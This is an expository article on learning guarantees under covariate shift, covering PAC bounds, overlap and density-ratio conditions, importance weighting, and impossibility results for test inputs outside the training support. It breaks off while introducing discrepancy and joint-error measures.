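# Learning guarantees under covariate shift when test inputs fall outside the training support

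## The setting: training inputs, test inputs and the guarantee sought

In supervised learning, a program receives examples with their correct answers and must produce a rule for answering new cases. Statistical learning theory studies when such a rule can be trusted and how many examples that takes. Most of its theorems assume that the new cases come from the same source as the examples.

Covariate shift drops part of that assumption. The relation between inputs and answers stays the same, but the training and test inputs come from different distributions. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a spam filter trained on a work mailbox and then moved to a private one. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives a more extreme example, in which a system that learned to spot abnormal lungs from scans made before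 2019 may miss the abnormalities that COVID-19 causes, because its training data contained none. In the second example, some test inputs lie where the training distribution puts no probability.

Below, P is the distribution of training inputs and Q the distribution of test inputs.

### The ordinary guarantee, with P equal to Q

The standard promise of the theory is that a learner will be "probably approximately correct", or PAC, a criterion that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Fix a set of inputs, two labels (0 and 1) and a hypothesis class H, which is the set of functions from inputs to labels among which the learner looks. There is a distribution P, unknown to the learner, and a true labelling function f. The learner receives m independent inputs from P with their labels and outputs a classifier h. Its error is the probability that h mislabels a fresh input:

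err_P(h) = P(x : h(x) ≠ f(x))

Two tolerances enter, an accuracy ε and a confidence parameter δ. A learner PAC-learns H if for every ε and δ there is a sample size m such that, for every distribution P and every f in H,

Pr[ err_P(h) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

where the outer probability runs over the random draw of the training sample. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, calls the smallest m that works for some learner the sample complexity. This is a strong promise, since m may not depend on P and the learner need know nothing about where inputs tend to fall. But the P that supplies the training inputs is also the P that measures the error.

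How large m must be depends on how flexible the class is. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if its functions can label that set in every possible way, and the VC dimension d (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the size of the largest set it shatters. For example, thresholds on the line are functions that output 0 below some point t and 1 from t onwards. They can give a single input either label, but they cannot give two inputs 1 on the left and 0 on the right, so d = 1. Half-planes in the plane have d = 3. The number of parameters does not reliably indicate d. Redko and colleagues mention a family of sine-wave classifiers with one adjustable frequency and infinite VC dimension.

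The central theorem, restated in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026), is that a class is PAC learnable over all distributions if and only if its VC dimension d is finite. For decades the known upper and lower bounds on the sample size m differed by a logarithmic factor. Hanneke removed that factor by showing that the best possible sample size is (d + log(1/δ))/ε, up to constants.

All this holds in the *realizable* setting, where some function in H labels everything correctly. The *agnostic* setting drops that assumption, and the learner aims only for an error within ε of that of the best function in H. The number of examples needed then rises to order (d + log(1/δ))/ε². Many real tasks fit an intermediate case, in which a fixed rule determines every label but need not belong to H. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and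 colleagues, 2026) shows that order 1/ε examples are enough in this case, up to logarithmic factors, for classes with a finite bound on the number of inputs where two of their functions can differ. Thresholds have no such bound, and classes like them still need order 1/ε² examples.

### The step that needs P and Q to be equal

The proof for thresholds is short. Let training inputs be uniform on [0, 1] and let the true label switch from 0 to 1 at t*. The learner places its threshold at the smallest training input with label 1, or outputs 0 everywhere if there is no such input. It errs only between t* and its threshold. For its error to exceed ε, all m training inputs must fall outside the interval of length ε just to the right of t*, which has probability (1 − ε)^m. (If t* is within ε of 1, the error cannot exceed ε.) With ε = 0.01, 300 examples bring this probability below 0.05.

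The length of that stretch is both the chance that a training input lands there and reveals the mistake, and the chance that a test input lands there and gets the wrong prediction. When test inputs come from Q, these two chances can differ. If P gives a region probability zero, no number of training inputs will reveal a mistake there, even though test inputs from Q may land there often.

The same step sits inside the general proofs. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, take a finite class with |H| functions, for which with probability at least 1 − δ

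err_P(h) − (training error of h) ≤ √( (log |H| + log(2/δ)) / 2m )

For a thousand functions, ten thousand examples and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 0.023. The bound rests on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent draws strays from its expected value. Training error is an average over draws from P, and its expected value is err_P(h). As Kouw and Loog point out, the inequality does not limit deviations from any other risk, so the bound does not carry over to err_Q(h). For an infinite class, the theory replaces |H| with a term in the VC dimension, but the same difficulty remains.

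What one would like under shift is easy to write down. For every f in H and every pair (P, Q) in some stated family,

Pr[ err_Q(h) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

with the training labels still coming from P alone. If the family contains only pairs with P = Q, this is ordinary PAC learning. If it contains all pairs, the demand is in general hopeless. The theory of covariate shift is largely a search for families in between, or for changes to the demand itself.

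### Covariate shift, and what the learner gets to see

In *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, Kpotufe and Martinet (2018) state the assumption that a single function η, defined on the whole input space, gives the probability η(x) that an input x has label 1, in both training and test. If the labelling rule f is deterministic, η takes only the values 0 and 1, and the assumption is that f does not change. Kouw and Loog distinguish covariate shift from prior shift, where the class proportions change but the distribution of inputs within each class does not, and from concept shift, where the labelling rule changes, for instance because a hospital starts to count more outcomes as "complications".

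They illustrate covariate shift with a survey that asks people on a city's main square whether the city is overpopulated. The sample has too many residents of the crowded centre and too few from the outskirts. Giving more weight to the few answers from the outskirts can correct this, but if nobody from the outskirts ever crosses the square, there are no answers to reweight.

Covariate shift requires the labelling rule η to stay the same between training and test, but this constrains η only where both distributions put probability. No training label ever appears at an input where P has no mass, so any labelling there is compatible with covariate shift and with every training set that P could produce.

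The learner always has labelled inputs from P, and in many analyses it also has unlabelled inputs from Q. *Analysis of Kernel Mean Matching under Covariate Shift* (Yu and Szepesvári, 2012) uses this arrangement, as do Goldwasser and colleagues, who mention an online platform that may label its users' public messages for training but, for privacy reasons, not the private messages it must also classify. The learner here never sees test labels. Some authors, including Kpotufe and Martinet, allow a few, but a learner that can get labels from the new region can use ordinary learning there, and the difficulty becomes how many labels it needs.

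### What counts as outside the training support

The support of P is the smallest closed set with probability 1 under P. Equivalently, as Kpotufe and Martinet put it, an input belongs to the support if every ball around it has positive probability under P. The outside mass, q0, is the probability under Q that an input falls outside the support of P.

The support can include points that are not in the training sample. Three hundred draws from the uniform distribution on [0, 1] form a finite set, and a fresh draw will almost surely differ from all of them but still lie in the support. Ordinary PAC learning generalises from the sampled points to the unsampled points between them, which can be difficult. Ben-David and colleagues build their lower bound on those unsampled points. With deterministic labels, a learner can memorise every point it has seen, so any remaining difficulty must come from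 the part of the support that the sample missed. That part shrinks as the sample grows. With m uniform draws, the expected distance between the largest draw and 1 is 1/(m + 1), whereas the region beyond 1 stays the same size however many draws are taken.

The support is also different from the convex hull of the sample, which is the smallest convex shape that contains all the training points. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, define extrapolation as prediction outside that hull. They argue that nearly all prediction above about a hundred dimensions is extrapolation, because the number of samples needed to keep new points inside the hull grows exponentially with the dimension. They tested this on standard image collections by picking coordinates at random from a pretrained image network's internal representation and counting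 the test images that fell inside the hull of the training images. With 10 coordinates, 95% of test images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and 90% from ImageNet (photographs) fell inside the hull. With 30 coordinates, the shares were 14% and 1%.

This does not show that neural networks cope with inputs outside the training support. If the test images come from the same distribution as the training images, they lie in its support with probability one, and the ordinary guarantee covers them whether or not they lie in the hull of the training sample. The appendix of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) illustrates this in two dimensions with points on a curve such as a circle, where each point falls outside the hull of the others. An input can also lie inside the hull but outside the support. If P is uniform on [0, 0.4] and [0.6, 1] together, the input 0.5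 is inside the hull once the sample has a point in each interval, but it is never inside the support. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, define extrapolation relative to the support instead, which is the sense that matters for learning guarantees under shift.

The condition q0 = 0 is easily confused with absolute continuity, a stronger condition which requires that every set with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. Let P be uniform on a square and Q uniform on a line segment of length 1 inside it. Every disc around a point of the segment has positive probability under P, so the segment lies within the support of P and q0 = 0. But the segment has no area, so P gives it probability zero while Q gives it probability one. Absolute continuity therefore fails, and no finite density ratio (how many times likelier an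 input is under Q than under P) exists. A small disc of radius r centred at an interior point of the segment has Q-probability 2r and P-probability proportional to r², so the ratio of the two grows without limit as r shrinks.

Kpotufe and Martinet measure how fast such quotients grow, using the example of a cube and a hyperplane through it. The growth there is moderate, and if the label probability varies smoothly, training points near the hyperplane still inform predictions on it. Without smoothness, a labelling rule could flip its answer exactly on the hyperplane and defeat a learner even with q0 = 0. Once the test support leaves the training support, their measure is infinite and training labels bring almost no benefit. Positive test mass outside the training support always breaks absolute continuity, but absolute continuity can also fail without it, as in the cube example.

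Papers define "support" differently. In *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) define it as the set of input-label pairs with positive density. They sort problems by whether the training and test supports match, one contains the other, or they partly overlap. They consider cases with test mass outside the training support more common nowadays because of biases in data collection.

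### Splitting the test error

Write S for the support of P. Every test input is either in S or not, so

err_Q(h) = Q(h(x) ≠ f(x) and x in S) + Q(h(x) ≠ f(x) and x not in S)

Q gives S the probability 1 − q0. Turning each term into a conditional probability gives

err_Q(h) = (1 − q0) × err_in(h) + q0 × err_out(h)

where err_in is the chance of a mistake on a test input that lies inside the support and err_out the chance of a mistake on one that lies outside. This is bookkeeping and needs no assumption about the labelling rule. Fang and colleagues make the same split for general loss functions, and show that the usual remedy of reweighting training examples recovers the first term only.

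One example will serve throughout. Training inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and test inputs uniform on [0, 1.25]. A fifth of the test inputs fall beyond 1, so q0 = 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. A test input that happens to fall in [0, 1] is uniform there, just like a training input, and so err_in(h) equals err_P(h). That is a convenience of the example; in general Q can also rearrange its mass within the support, and the first term then needs an argument of its own. Here the ordinary guarantee takes care of it:

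err_Q(h) = 0.8 × err_P(h) + 0.2 × err_out(h)

With the threshold learner and 300 labelled examples, the first term is at most 0.008 with 95% probability, and a million examples would make it negligible. The split alone only bounds the second term between 0 and 0.2, however many labelled examples there are. Two classifiers can agree on every input in [0, 1], and so have the same training error on any sample, even if one is right on every input beyond 1 and the other is wrong on all of them.

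The trivial bound err_out ≤ 1 always holds, so inputs outside the training support add at most q0 to the test error. If q0 were one in a million, most users would be satisfied with that bound. But the learner has to estimate q0 from samples alone. This is fairly easy on a line, where 300 training inputs are enough to locate the ends of the interval quite well. It is harder in general. Fang and colleagues note that the usual tests for whether two samples come from different distributions are poor at detecting whether the supports differ.

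Improving on the trivial bound requires either an assumption that connects the labels on [0, 1] to the labels beyond it, or a learner that can abstain on some inputs. The open question is what can be guaranteed about err_out when the learner gets no labels for inputs beyond 1.

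## Why overlap of supports is assumed, and what it gives

The usual way to deal with err_out is to assume that it never matters. *Overlap* is another name for absolute continuity: Q puts no mass where P puts none, and so q0 is zero. Most theorems about covariate shift start from it. A stricter form also limits the density ratio

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

where p and q are the densities of P and Q. *Strict overlap* requires a finite number B with w(x) ≤ B for every x.

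### Test error under a bounded ratio

Test error is the integral of q over the inputs that h mislabels. Under overlap, q(x) equals w(x) p(x) wherever test inputs fall, and so

err_Q(h) = ∫ 1[h(x) ≠ f(x)] w(x) p(x) dx ≤ B × err_P(h)

where 1[...] is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu (2018), in *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift*, use this inequality to show that any class that is PAC learnable without shift stays learnable under a bounded ratio. To reach test error ε, the learner aims for training error ε/B. At the optimal sample size that Hanneke proved, this takes about B times as many examples. The learner needs no test inputs for this, and it does not have to know w, only B.

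Suppose the running example were reversed, with training inputs uniform on [0, 1.25] and test inputs uniform on [0, 1]. The ratio would be 1.25 on [0, 1] and 0 beyond, so B = 1.25, and a training error of 0.01 would guarantee a test error of at most 0.0125. In the actual example, the ratio is 0.8 at every training input, but the inequality err_Q(h) ≤ 0.8 × err_P(h) does not hold. A classifier that is right on [0, 1] and wrong everywhere beyond has training error 0 and test error 0.2. The inequality fails because w(x) p(x) cannot replace q(x) beyond 1, where p is zero and q is not.

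The inequality is also weak in the agnostic setting, even with overlap, because B multiplies whatever training error the class cannot avoid. Let training inputs be uniform on [0, 1], let the true label be 1 between 0.2 and 0.5 and 0 elsewhere, and let the learner choose among classifiers that output 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. The best choice on the training distribution is to output 0 everywhere, with error 0.3. If test inputs are uniform on [0, 0.5], then B = 2 and this classifier has test error 0.6, the most the inequality allows. Yet the threshold at 0.2 makes no mistakes on the test inputs. More training examples would not lead the learner to it, because outputting 0 everywhere would still have the lowest training error.

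### Weighting the training examples

Importance weighting, which Shimodaira analysed for covariate shift in 2000, corrects the choice. The learner multiplies the loss on each training example by w(x) and minimises the weighted average

(1/m) × Σ w(xᵢ) × 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ f(xᵢ)]

Under overlap, the expected value of this average is err_Q(h), by the same substitution as before. In the example with the two label changes, training inputs below 0.5 get weight 2 and the others get weight 0. The expected weighted error is then 0.6 for outputting 0 everywhere and 0 for the threshold at 0.2, so the learner correctly picks the threshold.

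A related method, rejection sampling, keeps each training example with probability proportional to its weight and trains on the examples it keeps. Pagnoni and colleagues show that, for discrete distributions with finite spread, the number of examples it needs grows with the square of B.

An average can have the right expected value and still be useless if it fluctuates too much. Under overlap the weights have mean 1 over training inputs, because multiplying p by w gives q, which integrates to 1. Write V for their second moment, the mean of w(x)² under P. Their variance is V − 1. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, show that V largely determines how well weighting works. For a finite class and weights of at most B, with probability at least 1 − δ every h in H satisfies

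err_Q(h) ≤ (weighted training error of h) + 2BL/(3m) + √(2VL/m)

where L = log |H| + log(1/δ). They assume that the learner knows the weights exactly.

This bound is much tighter than one that uses only the largest weight. Suppose that 1% of test inputs fall in a region that holds 0.01% of the training inputs, and that the two distributions have the same shape within the region and the same shape outside it. The weights in the region are 100, but V is only about 2. For a thousand functions, ten thousand examples and δ = 0.05, the two extra terms add up to 0.13. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to weighted losses that range up to 100 gives a margin of 2.3, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Some dependence on V is unavoidable if the class contains a function that is always wrong and no single weight is too extreme, because then, with some fixed positive probability, the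 weighted error of some function differs from its true test error by at least √((V − 1)/4m).

The second moment can be finite even when B is not. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) contains a simple case, with two normal distributions of variance 1 and means 0 and 0.05. The ratio between them grows without limit, so no finite B exists, but it only reaches 2 about fourteen standard deviations out, where neither distribution will ever produce a point. The second moment is 1.0025. For such cases Cortes and colleagues prove

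err_Q(h) ≤ (weighted training error of h) + 2^(5/4) × √V × ((d log(2em/d) + log(4/δ))/m)^(3/8)

with d the VC dimension. The price of doing without B is the exponent 3/8 in place of 1/2. Logarithms aside, halving the last term takes about 6.3 times as many examples, where the usual square root would take 4.

Some learners do not need the weights. *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift* (2023) studies kernel methods, which predict from an input's similarity to the training inputs. If the ratio is bounded, the unweighted estimator converges at the optimal rate. If only the ratio's second moment is bounded, the unweighted estimator still converges to the right function, but more slowly, and weighting restores the optimal rate up to logarithmic factors.

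### Weighting without overlap

In the running example, p is 1 on [0, 1] and q is 0.8 on [0, 1.25], so every training example gets the weight 0.8. The weighted training error converges to 0.8 × err_in(h), which is the inside term of the test error. It omits the outside term, as Fang and colleagues found for reweighting in general. A learner that minimises the weighted error chooses the same function as one that ignores the weights, because multiplying every loss by 0.8 does not change which function has the lowest error.

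These weights are small and all equal, so their variance is zero, and the lack of overlap shows up only in their mean, which is 0.8 instead of 1. In general, the mean weight is the share of Q's probability that lies where p is positive. Any shortfall from 1 is the probability of test inputs in regions that no weighting of the training sample can cover.

Many users divide each weight by the sum of all the weights, which removes this symptom without their noticing. In the running example, every normalised weight is then 1/m, and the weighted error converges to err_in(h). For the classifier that is wrong everywhere beyond 1, the estimate is 0, even though the weights add up to 1. Cortes and colleagues prove that normalised and raw weights nearly agree in large samples, but their proof relies on the raw weights having mean 1, which requires overlap. In the example, the two differ by a factor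 of 1.25 at every sample size.

In practice, the weights are estimated. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (Adil and Błasiok, 2025) describes a common method, which is to train a classifier to tell test inputs from training inputs and convert its probabilities into ratios. With equal numbers of both, the ideal classifier for the running example gives an input in [0, 1] a 4/9 probability of being a test input, which converts to a ratio of (4/9)/(5/9) = 0.8. For inputs beyond 1, the probability is 1 and the ratio is infinite. The gap is therefore visible in the classifier's output on test inputs, but importance weighting uses the ratio only at training inputs, none of which lie beyond 1.

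### Keeping the outside mass in the bound

Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2017), in *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation*, give a bound that includes the missing term. Their learner produces a probability distribution ρ over classifiers and labels each input with a classifier drawn at random from ρ. Imagine drawing two classifiers independently. With two possible labels, either they disagree on an input, and exactly one of them is wrong, or they agree, and both are right or both wrong. The average error is therefore

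err_Q(ρ) = ½ dis_Q(ρ) + both_Q(ρ)

where dis_Q(ρ) is the probability that the two disagree on a test input and both_Q(ρ) the probability that both are wrong.

Unlabelled test inputs are enough to measure disagreement, wherever they fall. The probability that both are wrong depends on labels. Inside the training support, Germain and colleagues bound it by weighting the corresponding training quantity, and outside they assume the worst. For any k > 1 this gives

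err_Q(ρ) ≤ ½ dis_Q(ρ) + (mean of wᵏ under P)^(1/k) × both_P(ρ)^(1 − 1/k) + η

Here η is q0 times the largest error that any classifier in H makes on the outside inputs, so η is at most q0. As k grows, the factor in front approaches the largest ratio over the training support.

In the running example that largest ratio is 0.8, and the bound becomes ½ dis_Q(ρ) + 0.8 × both_P(ρ) + η, with η at most 0.2. If all the classifiers in ρ are right on [0, 1] and agree everywhere, the bound is 0.2, no better than the trivial one. If they are all right on [0, 1] but half output 0 beyond 1 and half output 1, the true average error is 0.1, but the bound can be as high as 0.25, because the outside inputs add to both the disagreement term and η.

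The theorem's bound stays finite when the supports differ, and it separates the part of the error that the data can bound from the part they cannot, but it does not reduce the error outside the training support. The algorithm that Germain and colleagues build on the theorem assumes that η is small. When η is not small, they suggest mapping the inputs into a new representation in which less test mass falls outside the training support.

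### Overlap that holds only on paper

Overlap by itself is a weak condition. Let P be the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let Q have mean 3 and the same variance. Both densities are positive on the whole line, so q0 = 0 and every test input has a finite ratio, w(x) = exp(3x − 4.5). For a difference μ between the means, the second moment is

V = mean of exp(2μx − μ²) under P = exp(μ²)

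which for μ = 3 is exp(9), about 8,100. To keep √(V/m) as small as it would be without shift, the learner needs 8,100 times as many examples.

Half of the test inputs exceed 3, but only 0.135% of the training inputs do, and two-thirds of training samples of size 300 contain no input above 3. With such a sample, the learner is hardly better off than if those test inputs lay outside the training support. The mean weight in such a sample is usually well below 1, as in the running example, although the true mean is 1. A low mean weight therefore indicates that the sample does not represent some of the test mass, but it does not show whether a larger sample would help.

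Cortes and colleagues demonstrate the failure in a two-dimensional example. Their training and test distributions are both mixtures of two normal distributions, with one centre in common, and the label depends on whether a point lies inside the circle of radius 1 around the origin. The learner chooses among straight lines that touch this circle. When the ratio of the training standard deviation to the test standard deviation was 0.3, the weighted learner's test error stayed close to 50% even with 5,000 examples. When the ratio was 0.75, it learned fairly quickly. This agrees with the theory, since for normal distributions V is finite only if the ratio exceeds about 0.71.

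One or two training examples can also have far more influence than the rest. If both distributions are Gaussian with mean 0, and the standard deviations are 1 in training and 10 in test, the most extreme of m training inputs has a weight of order m^0.99, while all m weights should add up to about m. The label of that one input therefore has a huge influence on what the learner chooses.

Many practitioners cap large weights. In the experiment with ratio 0.75, capping changed nothing until it reached the largest 1% of the weights, and then performance got worse. Sorting the weights into bins and replacing each weight with its bin's average sped up learning. Both methods add some bias to reduce variance, and neither adds information about regions where the sample has no points.

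### Strict overlap in high dimension

Strict overlap rules out these cases by assumption, but the assumption becomes very strong when inputs have many features. For example, if 100 independent normal features each have variance 1 and every mean shifts by 0.3 between training and test, the two distributions are hard to tell apart on any one feature. The second moment of the density ratio is only exp(0.09), about 1.09, for each feature, but these second moments multiply across features to give exp(9) again.

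D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, prove a general result of this kind. They study causal inference, where the two groups are treated and untreated people, but the mathematics also applies when the groups are training and test inputs. If the groups are mixed in equal numbers, e(x) is the probability that an input x comes from the test group. Their strict overlap condition is η ≤ e(x) ≤ 1 − η for some η above 0 (not the η of Germain and colleagues). By Bayes' theorem, η = 0.1 means that the density ratio lies between 1/9 and 9 everywhere.

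The difference between the test mean and the training mean of any quantity g equals the training mean of (g − its training mean) × (w − 1). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the standard deviation of g times the standard deviation of w, and strict overlap bounds the standard deviation of w regardless of the number of features. Taking g to be the projection of the features onto the direction of the difference between the test and training mean vectors gives a bound on the length of that difference. With n independent features of variance 1 and η = 0.1, the length is at most 2.67, so the average difference per feature is at most 2.67/√n, which is 0.27 for 100 features and 0.027 for 10,000.

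A learning guarantee requires only an upper bound on w, but this helps little. With w ≤ 9 and no lower bound, the same argument gives 2.83/√n.

D'Amour and colleagues show that for strict overlap to hold, each new feature must on average carry less and less information about which group an input belongs to. This conclusion weakens if the features are strongly correlated, because when a few underlying factors account for most of the variation, the features can all shift together and strict overlap can still hold. It also weakens if the two groups differ only through a small set of features or some other summary of the input, because overlap in that summary then implies overlap in the whole.

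Their results also provide a check on strict overlap. With η = 0.1, no classifier can tell the two groups apart with more than 90% accuracy, so the condition fails if a classifier does better on fresh inputs from an equal mixture of the two.

One remedy in causal inference is trimming, or discarding inputs where the groups do not overlap. If the best classifier can tell the groups apart with 99% accuracy, the share of inputs with a propensity score e(x) between 0.1 and 0.9 is at most 0.01/0.1, or 10%. Trimming to that range would discard at least 90% of the inputs, and an estimate from the rest would describe a different population.

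*A First Course in Causal Inference (2023)* describes a tension in causal analysis between overlap and the assumption that the recorded features include everything that affects both the treatment and the outcome. Recording more features usually makes that assumption more plausible, but it also makes the treatment easier to predict, which makes overlap less plausible. Covariate shift has a similar problem. If an unrecorded factor influences the labels and changes between training and test, the labelling rule appears to change. Recording that factor can restore the assumption of a fixed rule while giving the two input distributions another way to differ.

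### Unbounded ratios with training inputs nearby

Some theorems allow the ratio to be infinite at some inputs, so long as training inputs are not too rare around them. Kpotufe and Martinet's measure, the *transfer exponent*, is a number γ such that for some constant C > 0, every x in the test support and every small radius r,

P(ball of radius r around x) ≥ C × r^γ × Q(ball of radius r around x)

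A bounded ratio corresponds to γ = 0, but the condition can also hold when the ratio is unbounded. Let Q be uniform on [0, 1] and let P have density 2x there. The ratio 1/(2x) is unbounded near 0 and its second moment is infinite, so none of the weighting bounds above applies. Training inputs near 0 are scarce but still occur: the interval [0, r] has probability r² under P and r under Q, and the condition holds with γ = 1. In Kpotufe and Martinet's error rate for smoothly varying label probabilities, γ has the same effect as adding γ dimensions to the input space.

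In the running example no γ works, because a small ball around 1.1 has probability zero under P.

Hanneke and Kpotufe, in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (2019), use "transfer exponent" for a different quantity, which compares errors rather than the probabilities of balls. It requires that for every function in the class, the excess test error raised to a fixed power is at most a constant times the excess training error. Because this exponent depends on the function class, it can exist even when the supports are disjoint, so it is more a substitute for overlap than a relaxation of it.

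In other recent work, Adil and Błasiok keep the ratio but allow it to exceed a level proportional to B on a set with test probability at most ε. They study a simpler task than learning, which is to estimate the average of a bounded function over the test distribution from its values on training inputs. If the function is the loss of a fixed classifier, this average is the classifier's test error. Their algorithm learns the two densities separately, discards training examples where the estimated ratio exceeds B, and weights the rest. If the density estimates are good enough, order B²/ε² labelled examples reduce the error to order ε. This is surprising because most researchers had thought that dividing one estimated density by another was too unstable to be useful.

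The guarantee tolerates bad regions, but only to a limited extent. In the running example, the bad set includes everything beyond 1, so ε must be at least 0.2, and the guarantee is no better than the trivial bound. For normal distributions with means 3 apart and ε = 0.05, B has to be about 50,000, and B²/ε² is about 10¹². When the algorithm instead estimates the ratio by logistic regression, for distributions from a common parametric family, the number of examples in the proven bound grows as ε⁻⁸. Adil and Błasiok note that if the supports are disjoint, the task is impossible even for someone who knows both densities exactly.

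Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, tackle the estimation of the ratio itself. One of their examples has P uniform on [0, 1] and Q with density −log x, so that the ratio is infinite at 0 but its second moment is 2. They require some moment of order higher than 2 to be finite. Kernel methods produce bounded functions and cannot represent an unbounded ratio directly, so the method first estimates a relative ratio

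φ(x) = w(x) / (αw(x) + 1 − α)

which compares Q with a mixture of P and Q, where α is the share of Q. This never exceeds 1/α. With α = ½, a ratio of 9 becomes 1.8 and a ratio of 99 becomes 1.98. The method then caps the estimate slightly below 1/α and converts it back into an ordinary ratio. The cap matters because near 1/α a tiny error in φ becomes an enormous error in w. If the number of unlabelled inputs grows fast enough relative to the number of labelled ones, the weighted regression that follows converges at a near-optimal rate over a range of smoothness levels.

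The theory requires overlap because the ratio must exist almost everywhere under Q. In the running example with α = ½, the relative ratio is 0.89 on [0, 1] and exactly 2 beyond 1, where converting it back to the ordinary ratio would require dividing by zero. Capping would give a large finite weight there, but there are no labelled examples beyond 1 to apply it to.

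## Why no learner succeeds without further assumptions

Importance weighting cannot make up for the missing labels beyond 1, and neither can any other method. If the labelling rule may be anything at all outside the training support, then every learner that must answer on every input has a test error of at least q0/2 under some rule, however many examples it gets. (A learner that may abstain can avoid these errors by leaving some inputs without a label.)

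### Two labelling rules that produce the same data

Let f and g be two labelling rules that agree on the training support and give opposite labels everywhere outside it. In the running example, f could output 0 below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upward, while g matches f up to 1 and outputs 0 above 1. Suppose either may be the true rule. Covariate shift holds in both cases, because neither rule changes between training and test.

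The learner receives labelled inputs from P and unlabelled inputs from Q. With probability one, all the labelled inputs fall in the support of P, where f and g give the same labels. The unlabelled inputs come from Q whether f or g is the true rule. The data therefore have the same distribution under f as under g, and the learner computes the same classifier h from any given data in both cases.

Now take a test input outside the support. There f and g disagree, and since there are only two labels, h agrees with one of them and is wrong under the other. Adding this up over all the outside inputs gives

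(err_Q(h) if f is true) + (err_Q(h) if g is true) ≥ q0

so at least one of the two errors is q0/2 or more. In the running example, that is 0.1.

This holds for every possible set of data, so under at least one of the two rules the learner's error is at least q0/2 with probability at least 1/2. Therefore no learner has a PAC guarantee with ε below q0/2 and δ below 1/2. This limit applies even to a learner given P, Q and every label on [0, 1] exactly.

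The lower bound cannot be raised for two labels, because a learner that knows the labels on [0, 1] and tosses a fair coin for each input beyond 1 has an expected test error of 0.1 under every labelling rule. A learner that always answers 1 beyond 1 has an error of 0 under f but 0.2 under g. With k labels, using k rules that each give the outside inputs a different label raises the lower bound to (1 − 1/k) × q0, which is 0.18 for ten labels.

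A small VC dimension does not help by itself. The class containing only f and g has VC dimension 1, and without shift it is very easy to learn, because one labeled point on which they differ identifies the true function. In the running example, the training data never include such a point. The argument fails only if there are grounds for excluding f or g before any data are observed.

### What covariate shift requires outside the support

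Since covariate shift does not constrain the labels where P has no mass, no labels collected there can test the assumption.

Suppose that someone collected labels for test inputs in the running example, with f as the training rule. Many labels of 0 around 0.7 would be evidence against covariate shift, because training inputs around 0.7 have label 1. Labels around 1.1 could not be evidence against it, whatever their values, because there are no training labels there to contradict. The covariate shift assumption holds automatically beyond 1, so it gives the learner no information there.

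Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, point out a similar weakness inside the support. When there are far more possible inputs than examples, the training and test samples probably share no inputs, in which case any labels on them are consistent with covariate shift. The labels around 0.7 are evidence against covariate shift only if we also assume that the rule does not flip back and forth between neighbouring inputs.

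Covariate shift can still be a very reasonable assumption. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) gives the example of X-rays taken with similar but different machines, where doctors would probably diagnose a patient the same way from either machine's X-ray. But the paper adds that a guarantee also requires either overlap or a known parametric form for the labelling function.

### A single unseen input

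One unseen input is enough to make a classifier fail if test inputs are concentrated on it. Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022) prove this in *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* for learners that convert each input into a representation, such as a list of features, and then train a predictor on the representations. Their learner is given the exact training distribution but no information about the test distribution. They compare it with a learner that uses a constant representation, which maps every input to the same value, so the predictor gives every input the most common training label.

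Suppose the learned representation does better than the constant one on some test distribution outside the training support. Then its predictor must give some unseen input x* a label other than the most common one. Ruan and colleagues construct a second test distribution that puts probability 1 − δ on x*, gives x* the most common label, and spreads the remaining δ as the training distribution does. Covariate shift holds because x* never occurs in training. If the representation is deterministic, the predictor is always wrong on x*, so its error is at least 1 − δ, while the constant predictor's error is at most δ.

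For example, let training inputs be uniform on [0, 1], with label 0 below 0.6 and label 1 above. A threshold classifier that has learned this rule perfectly outputs 1 at 1.1. Suppose 99% of test inputs are exactly 1.1, with true label 0, and the rest are uniform on [0, 1]. The threshold classifier then has an error of 0.99, while a classifier that always outputs 0 has an error of 0.004.

The error is so much larger than q0/2 because the construction chooses Q and the label of x* after the learner's predictions are fixed. In the argument with f and g, by contrast, the learner may use unlabelled test inputs and can predict at random to limit its worst-case expected error.

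Ruan and colleagues suggest that their result may explain why methods for generalising to new domains have struggled to beat plain training on standard benchmarks. The proof does not establish this, because it does not show how often harmful test distributions occur in practice. It shows that for every test distribution on which a representation helps, there are infinitely many on which it hurts, but these can differ from one another only in δ.

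A representation is provably optimal if and only if it preserves the information that determines the labels and has the same support in every domain. Finding such a representation requires some knowledge of the test domains, which the training labels do not provide.

### Adding a small discrepancy or a small joint error

Better guarantees might be possible if we consider only training and test distributions that resemble each other. Ben-David and colleagues examine two measures of resemblance, both of which depend on the hypothesis class H. The discrepancy is the largest difference between P and Q in how often two functions in H disagree. Two thresholds disagree on an interval, so for thresholds the discrepancy is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same interval. The joint error λ is the smallest sum of training and test error that a single function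 in H achieves.

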